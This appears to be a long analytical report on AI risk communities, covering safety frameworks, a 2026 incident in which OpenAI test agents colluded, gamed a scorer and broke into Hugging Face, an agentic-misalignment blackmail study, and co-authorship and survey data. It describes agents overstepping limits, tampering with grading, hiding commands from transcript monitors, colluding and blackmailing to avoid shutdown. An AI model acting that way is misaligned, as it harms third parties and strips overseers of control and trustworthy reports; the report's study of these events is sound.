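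A company that signs therefore can't leave misalignment to future work, as Google DeepMind did in 2024. Under the code, companies should also consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as what it can do. The code may have influenced Google DeepMind, which added its manipulation threshold two months after the code appeared. Its weakness is that each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. With weapons, outside experts can challenge that decision using what they know about past attacks, but there is much less experience of losing control of an AI system.

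### Do companies measure what is easiest to measure?

The first threshold to trigger stronger safeguards concerned misuse. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 (MarketNews, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, 2026), when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, though it had not established that it could. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with its ChatGPT agent. Thresholds for other risks may also have had an effect since then. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy shortly before its shares began trading, amid criticism of its work towards AI that can build its own successors.

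Critics of safety frameworks say that companies measure what is easiest to measure, and the companies' own documents offer some support for this. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to cover fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar compromise in biology. A threshold based on the likelihood and severity of an attack would measure the risk directly but would be hard to apply reliably. Companies' frameworks have instead converged on measuring how much a model helps non-experts, which is easier.

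Anthropic's own safety goals give another example. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted an internal method that would find jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It built an automated system, compared the findings, and declared the goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. A model's honesty would be hard to test with such a clear comparison. Eight weeks after declaring the goal complete, Anthropic said its misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. The two statements may concern different filters, but a company can evidently meet a measurable target and still lack the protection it needs.

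The criticism is less convincing as an explanation of why companies addressed weapons first. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, so companies had good reason to start there even if the risk had been hard to test for. They also sometimes act without a clear measurement. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025 because its tests were inconclusive. A rule of adding safeguards when tests are inconclusive would also be useful for misalignment, where they usually are, but a company that followed it strictly might have to restrict every advanced model it built.

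### Anthropic's delay and pause in November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped write both the 2016 paper on accidents and the 2018 report on malicious use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treated misuse and loss of control as separate dangers. He wrote that whether people can misuse a system depends on its safeguards, while keeping control of it depends on careful training, on being able to see what the model is doing, and on developers' willingness to hold it back.

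Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated reason, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. The company had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

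As in Google DeepMind's rules, the misuse filters could wait until release, but alignment and security could not. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed training because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He did not attribute the delay to an incident or a failed test. Anthropic therefore paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause, and it based the decision more on judgement than on a measured threshold. Relying on judgement avoids the difficulty of testing for misalignment, but outsiders can't easily predict when it will lead to another pause, or check whether it should have.

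The delay was a real disadvantage in a race where, by Amodei's account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei also asked for laws that would bind his competitors. One would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

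## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Companies' safety frameworks rely on tests of the worst a model can do. In July 2026, during one of these tests at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents assigned to hack test programs broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack the company, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. Two of the three work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

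### From an impossible task to a real attack

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Agents were told that they could use only the specified weakness and that any other method would fail. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work so that it could measure its models' full hacking ability.

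Some of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's makers put the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave notes on the server that supplied software packages to all the agents, and it used the server to ask for ideas. Within hours more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other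 agents. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without hacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't earned its flag properly. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned". To fool the scorer, hundreds of agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify their own records or tamper with the grading.

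According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

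The agents seem to have gone there mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as looking for answers to steal. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, which fits the scorer explanation better. However, the investigators had no time to check the classifications and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

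### Two months of warnings

The agents had been leaving each other notes since May, when one looking for a missing file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's report lists several later occasions when someone at the company saw part of the problem.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with the help of other agents' notes | An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access |
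| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that it could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package server, where they had gained administrator rights | Took the server offline, fixed the flaw it had found and restarted cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Didn't notice the attack |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Began investigating after a security alert |

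Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, writing that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to Cyber Daily. In that scenario, a criminal or a government is normally behind the agent. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's site, and realized that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

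The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also proposed a change to the company's code, which never took effect. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

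The agents that got into OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July went further in one respect than the earlier agents, which had broken into another company hoping to find private information about an evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents built on others' work to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

### The alignment reading

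Many alignment researchers saw a group of agents pursuing a goal that nobody had given them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The case also comes close to misalignment in Shah and colleagues' narrow sense. It was unclear what the agents understood in the UK institute's test that month, but the agents in the Hugging Face break-in often wrote down what they understood. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

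A few agents held back. One recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and a third vetoed this as social engineering, even though the group was already using hacked machines. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Some agents also sacrificed their own chances of success to help the others. To find out how the scorer worked, the group needed volunteers for experiments that might end their runs, and agents pressured those that hesitated. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This looks less like pure altruism because the agent believed its own task was already lost. But many agents also shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores.

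Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compared the incident with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. She thought the attack was more than halfway from there to "full-blown AI takeover". In the route she fears, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to find it. They then draw in newer, more capable models. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the agents come to control the company and its future models, while governments grow dependent on those models. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

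That forecast goes well beyond the evidence. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and Wijk and colleagues found no plan that extended beyond the test. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. The agents did develop a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of it.

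The alignment reading is most convincing about where the behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had earned rewards for similar tricks. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and got its reward. Probing of this kind and the more serious forms of unauthorized communication between agents both became more common during training. OpenAI thinks the model had learned from exercises with an official collaboration tool that cooperating earned rewards, and then cooperated where it had no permission to.

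Greater capability made the problem worse, because agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI also ran tens of thousands of agents at once. If only one agent in 10,000 would think of leaving a note for strangers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one agent in a run of 30,000 will do it, and after that the others only have to find the note.

On this view, OpenAI should have treated the notes in May as a sign of what its training was teaching the model. It should have looked for rewarded cheating, removed impossible tasks and kept the model out of hacking tests until the company understood the behaviour. But this leaves out much of what happened in July. The agents' motives don't explain why staff let the June run continue or why nobody noticed 70,000 messages. The setting also mattered a great deal. In OpenAI's later experiments, the model's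 tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than 99% when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. An alignment researcher might answer that the instructions suppressed the tendency without removing it.

### The security reading

Many security practitioners thought there was a simpler explanation, which was that OpenAI had neglected basic precautions. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, discussed this incident and similar ones at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. He found that in all three cases nobody was watching the agents in real time, and that it wasn't clear anyone could have stopped them. His remedy was "Don't test without monitoring, and don't monitor without control". He reported that security veterans were saying they would have faced lawsuits or jail for running tests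 this way.

Martin compared the agents to badly behaved small children, who don't know right from wrong and whose parents are responsible for them. As precedent for holding owners responsible, he cited two 2017 cyberattacks, North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya. Both spread far beyond what their makers seem to have intended, but Western governments still blamed the two countries.

He also thought people were making too much of the incidents, since the tests were highly artificial and the real harm was "negligible; arguably it is zero". He wrote that in the same weeks Iran appeared to have broken into water systems in the United States without using AI, and that the British press had barely mentioned it. But Martin saw the point of security expert Bruce Schneier's question about what sort of international crisis would have followed if the attacking model had been Chinese.

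The security reading explains nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table. OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials for the package server until early July, so a single flaw could affect all of them. The company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the server, and it admits in its report that leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. A security manager would have stopped the run in June, kept the agents apart, monitored them live and given somebody the authority to shut them down. Readers of Cotra's essay suggested an even simpler precaution, using a machine with no connection to the internet or other machines. That would have worked, but only if OpenAI had found another way to supply the software that many tasks needed.

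This reading doesn't explain why the agents tried to get through the gaps in security. An ordinary program on a badly secured network stays where it is. OpenAI had also closed the route that agents used in June, and the agents found another within days. It is hard to see them as children who don't understand what they are doing when transcripts show agents discussing whether the attack was ethical and mostly going ahead.

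Some in the security and policy community did not share Martin's view. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed the incidents at Level 2 on the institute's scale for loss of control and asked whether the leading companies' models had crossed a shared threshold of ability. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained, "Barely anyone treated it as a scandal," and called for stronger federal oversight. Members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident on 23 July when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

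OpenAI's report has separate chapters on security and alignment. The alignment chapter discusses why OpenAI's models cheated. Much of the security chapter warns that criminals and hostile governments will soon use similar groups of agents to launch attacks deliberately. That forecast is reasonable, but the chapter is drawing a lesson about misuse from an attack that nobody intended.

### What the investigators could not examine

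OpenAI set many of the limits on the evidence for both readings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had asked the outside investigators to look only at a short period in July. Training, safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope, so the investigators could not test the parts of each reading that matter most. OpenAI could also remove confidential details. Wijk and colleagues wrote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stood by their conclusions.

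METR wants future investigations to cover whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, required by law if companies won't grant it.

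Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens (roughly, word fragments), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. As a reviewer, the model often adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

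### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

In September the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) tried to reconcile the readings. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they wrote that both communities had made important points but that the polarization between them was counterproductive. They were best known for *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In it they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species, which put them close to the tool side of the old debate about tools and agents.

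Kapoor and Narayanan mostly sided with the security practitioners on the July incident. They thought that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions and that these incidents were "primarily a security story". In their view, alignment researchers treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume an endless list of harms will follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each one. They consider hacking the urgent case because agents can carry out an entire attack by themselves, and they want similar defences against biological and military risks.

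They disagreed with security practitioners about how easy the remedy is. They argued that methods companies already know about would have stopped this attack, but that securing AI agents takes more than applying 30-year-old practices to a new kind of software. They called this work "AI control" and wanted funding to research how to control more capable agents, turn existing research into usable tools, and change companies so that staff use those tools. They expected an extra dollar spent on control to achieve more than one spent on alignment.

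They also wanted policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. A company that has to pay for an agent's break-in has a reason to monitor its tests whether or not it believes in misalignment. Liability works less well for the disasters that alignment researchers fear most, since a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Besides liability, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed standards for how AI companies govern themselves, to end the habit of moving fast and breaking things.

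The essay is frank about its authors' mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing because they had concentrated on what happens once a product is in wide use. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking while remaining weak in others. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong critique from before the incident, summarizes their earlier prediction that people's work would increasingly consist of controlling AI, but hardly anyone at OpenAI was doing that work in July.

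They did think the incident supported another of their claims, that AI's dangers would grow gradually enough for society to respond. The agents had attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". Cotra had drawn the opposite conclusion two weeks earlier. She doubted that people would get another warning this clear, because later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could hide the problem. Both sides agree about how visible the July agents were, but the incident can't settle their disagreement about whether the next group will be as easy to see.

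The investigators' experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is also relevant to the choice between control and alignment. People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so control methods increasingly use one AI system to watch another. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it was tested on, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for control. But if a reviewer tends to excuse the agents it watches, the control system itself has an alignment problem. Control was probably the easier remedy in July, but it will remain so only while the reviewers are reliable.

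### Treating a model as an insider

Security specialists use the term *insider threat* for harm that comes from somebody with legitimate access. The insider may be an employee who steals, one who makes a mistake, or one whose password a criminal has taken. The precautions are largely the same for all three. Companies give people only the access they need, keep records, require a second person's approval for risky actions and make sure they can suspend an account at once. Shah and colleagues' second line of defence applies much the same measures to an AI model.

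Anthropic tested the comparison in June 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal and control of an email account at an invented firm. In the best-known version, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and would shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. Many models threatened to reveal the affair.

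| Model | Runs in which it attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In another version, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched their assigned goal. Telling them not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options and had put the secret it could use for blackmail where it was sure to find it. Anthropic knew of no such case in a real deployment. Claude Opus 4 also attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. The experiments did show that a model with an innocent task might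 knowingly act against the organization it worked for. A year later OpenAI's agents did so on real computers, although no one had threatened to replace them.

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recommended this approach to businesses generally. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, October 2026). The ability to stop the agents would have helped in July if anyone had been watching. But neither error nor compromise quite describes agents that knew the rule and broke it. A manager who plans only for those two risks may not expect the model to look for a way around the controls.

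The comparison with employees also fails for second approvals. Two clerks will often catch each other's mistakes, but two copies of the same model may fail together, like Scharre's automatic air-defence batteries, in which case the second approval adds almost nothing. In July the agents had their own system of approvals and vetoes, which stopped an email but did not prevent the break-in.

### California's lawsuit

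California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The allegation puts the responsibility on the company, as Martin, Kapoor and Narayanan had wanted, and a court could accept it without deciding whether the agents had goals of their own. No outside user deliberately got around OpenAI's safeguards, so the company also lacks a defence that might help it in a jailbreak case.

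Much may depend on whether the harm was "foreseeable", because negligence law generally holds people responsible only for the kind of harm they should have anticipated. In its report, OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the agents did use flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI also records two months of warnings in the report and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Alignment research may also help the state. Researchers, including some at OpenAI, had been warning about reward hacking for ten years, which makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have expected its models to cheat.

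## How separate the communities are, by count and by survey

Much of the evidence that AI risk has separate communities comes from histories, interviews and close observation, like that of Ahmed and colleagues. Researchers who look for two camps this way will usually find them, so counts are a useful check. The most detailed count of who works with whom covers a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics.

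### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller published *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* in December 2025. They began with 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

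Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed. Authors got scores from their papers in the same way.

Roytburg and Miller then measured *homophily*, the share of collaborations that stay within a group. Suppose there are ten pairs of co-authors. Five pairs are two safety researchers, three are two ethics researchers, and two are one of each. Eight of the ten pairs stay within a group, so homophily is 80%.

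That number needs to be compared with what chance would produce. The shuffled-label test keeps the ten pairs and reassigns the ten labels at random. Each researcher shares a label with four of the other nine, so on average 44% of the pairs match. If hardly any of a thousand shuffles reaches 80%, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

In the real network, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same community, a measure called homophily. Random labels would give roughly 50%, and chance almost never produced a figure as high as the real one. The result also passed a second test, which kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were. The published percentages imply that of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers and 169 joined one of each.

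The headline figure probably makes the two fields look more separate than they are. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them were mixed, meaning they used the vocabulary of both fields. Yet the homophily figures for safety (73.5%), ethics (68.2%) and everyone (83.1%) are exactly consistent with each other if every author is counted as either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the headline figure doesn't count them as mixed, though they are some evidence against a divide.

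Another headline result is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results behind this claim are for authors rather than papers, and concern the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. If Ann has written with Bob and Bob has written with Carol, Ann and Carol are two steps apart and Bob is the bridge.

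| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics chains that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics chains that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The homophily result deserves more weight than the second and third rows. The second row is much less striking than the headline. A few prolific people link this network together however its members are labeled, so we can learn little from the 88.1% about safety and ethics in particular. The third row is better evidence of a gap, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, a slightly lower share than for pairs with one researcher from each field. By seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

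### Misuse and misalignment under one label

None of this measures how separate people who work on misuse are from people who work on misalignment, because the study mostly counts both as safety. Its safety keywords include "AI misuse" and "AI weaponization" as well as "loss of control" and "power-seeking". Some misuse topics count as ethics instead, including "disinformation", "deepfakes" and "surveillance technology". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers both weapons and propaganda, so it would probably count as a mixture of safety and ethics. Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote both that report and the 2016 paper on accidents, but under this method they would hardly count as a link between misuse and misalignment.

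The study also leaves out much of the security side. Roytburg and Miller describe AI security as a "related field", and they instructed the language model not to count protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats as AI safety. Their twelve conferences include a small one on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which supplied 112 papers, but none of the main computer-security conferences, such as USENIX Security. They also don't cover think-tank reports by security analysts or forum posts by alignment researchers.

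The safety label is also less reliable than it looks. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI research treats racism, Silva and Serena Oduro classified 69,290 conference papers. As a check, they looked up 1,882 of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* had counted as safety, and agreed with that label for only 27.3% of them. They put most of the rest under general machine learning or under reliability, which covers work such as making an image classifier cope with noise. The 83.1% may therefore partly reflect the distance between ethics researchers and ordinary engineers.

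Silva and Oduro also define safety to include both misuse and misalignment, but their breakdown of 2,182 safety papers by subject gives a rough idea of what the papers cover. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 761 papers, and red teaming for 422. Only 14 are mainly about scheming and deception, and one is mainly about biological risk. These counts are based on abstracts and exclude workshops, journals and preprints. Still, they suggest that machine-learning conferences publish little of the work most characteristic of either community.

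Other studies of the field have similar limits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They found different emphases but shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Their safety list groups RAND, a research institute with a long history in defence, with MIRI and Redwood Research, so the comparison can't show any distance between these organizations. They considered studying the communities themselves but decided that this would need sociological or anthropological research.

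*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) comes closest to mapping safety and security. It groups words that often occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers, and one of its four clusters is adversarial attacks and defences. This suggests that research on attackers has its own vocabulary even within safety. It doesn't show that a separate group of people does that research, since the same researcher can write about both attacks and reward hacking.

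Some scholars doubt that counting camps is the right approach. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes ethics and safety as overlapping communities and argues that a two-way split is an inaccurate model of the debate. A method that gives every author one of two labels can't test this objection, because it always produces two groups and can only measure how often they mix.

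### What security practitioners say they fear

A survey can reach people who never submit papers to conferences. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national-security practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

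The questionnaire had more than 70 questions on threats, forecasts, warfare and policy, with optional sections for specialists. One question asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. The four leading answers, with the share of respondents who put each in their top three, were:

- misuse by adversaries, for example with AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons (72%);
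- automated disinformation (51%);
- security weaknesses in AI systems (39%);
- people gradually ceding agency to AI systems (39%).

Misuse came first by a wide margin, which fits the usual picture of the security community. But the results allow only a loose comparison with misalignment, because none of the four answers describes a system pursuing goals that nobody gave it. People can cede agency for convenience, even to a system that does exactly what they ask. All respondents also saw the options in the same order, which may have favored those near the top.

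Respondents took loss of control seriously when the survey asked about it directly. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of them put the chance at 10% or more. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, so the answers were not a reaction to that news.

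It is hard to know what respondents understood by "outside human control". Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050, so many respondents may have been thinking of smaller incidents, perhaps like the one that made the news soon after the survey.

The security specialists' answers also suggest that they worry about more than deliberate misuse. Among the 42 who answered the nuclear section, the leading worries were mistaken AI advice and people trusting it too much under time pressure. In their written comments, the outcome they feared most was accidental nuclear war. Another 42 people answered the cyber section, and none of them was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. These answers suggest that the tradition of Scharre and the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons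 directive is still strong.

Some respondents criticized their own community for treating AI as a tool. One wrote that officials see it as "a tool to acquire" when they should see it as a "strategic environment" that changes deterrence and the speed of decisions. This partly supports the explanation that the two communities pictured AI differently. But the respondent's alternative was still about competition between countries and, like the tool view, did not treat AI as an agent with its own aims.

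Written answers about misalignment are harder to weigh. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report in one summary that most respondents thought their community took misalignment and the erosion of human oversight too lightly, but in the detailed findings they attribute concern about these problems to "a smaller but insistent group". The second description is probably safer, since the questions asking for written answers were optional.

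### How far to trust the survey

The sponsors have a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Verman and Karlen (2026), in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*, list a programme on AI systems that improve themselves among the think tank's projects. When the think tank announced the survey project, in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, it already held that AI was "advancing faster than our ability to govern it". The survey's authors say they alone are responsible for the analysis.

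The think tank's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), opened with the finding that a majority of experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. It includes the 16% whose two answers fell in the same range.

The think tank sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and paid $150 for each completed questionnaire. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already considered AI important, and 85% of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. Cybersecurity Dive's description of the survey as "a high-quality snapshot" of the fears behind policy discussions is fair for people who specialize in AI, but a typical colonel or customs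 official might give much lower odds of losing control of AI. The finding that misuse ranks first is easier to trust, because the Future of Life Institute had more reason to want a different result.

The survey also didn't put its questions to a comparison group of alignment researchers, so it can't show how the two communities differ. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes the launch event, where one speaker saw more agreement about AI and biological weapons among the respondents than among people who build biological AI models or work in laboratories. Only 25 people took that section of the survey, and 70% of those who answered thought AI was already making such weapons meaningfully easier to develop or would do so within three years. The speaker was comparing their answers with conversations.

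### How to measure the gap directly

No published study seems to measure how often people who work on misuse collaborate with people who work on misalignment. Researchers have measured how separate safety is from ethics and what one group of security practitioners believes. It is reasonable to infer from employers, funders, forums and career histories that misuse and misalignment have separate communities, but nobody can yet quantify the separation.

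A direct count could start with the public data and code from *Mind the Gap!*. Researchers would relabel each paper by whether the harm in its threat model comes from a person's intent, the AI system's behaviour, both or neither. They would need to check a good sample by hand, because Silva and Oduro agreed so little with the earlier labels. They would also have to add computer-security conferences, think-tank reports and Alignment Forum posts, and keep the mixed authors as a separate group.

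The shuffled-label test would also need to change, because people who attend the same conference are likely to write together whatever their subject. Researchers could shuffle the labels once across the whole network and once only among authors who publish in the same places. If the gap were large in the first test and nearly disappeared in the second, the separation would mostly reflect where people work and publish.

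A matching survey would draw people at random from lists of both communities, put the options in random order and include misalignment by name. It could also describe a case like the hospital leak without giving the cause, and ask how likely each explanation is, whom to call first and whose job it is to prevent a repeat. If the two groups gave different odds that the agent had acted on its own, they would seem to picture AI differently. If they gave similar odds but would call different people first, that would point to their institutions as the source of the split. If each group recognized both dangers but considered one of them someone else's job, the split would look like a division of work.

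## Proposals to replace the distinction, and the case for keeping it

A count or survey like the one just described would still sort harms into misuse and misalignment. Several writers want to replace that division, some by adding a category and others by merging the two.

### Looking further back than the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, in which a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. Policymakers then concentrate on that step by writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to studying an avalanche by asking what set it off, when it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep.

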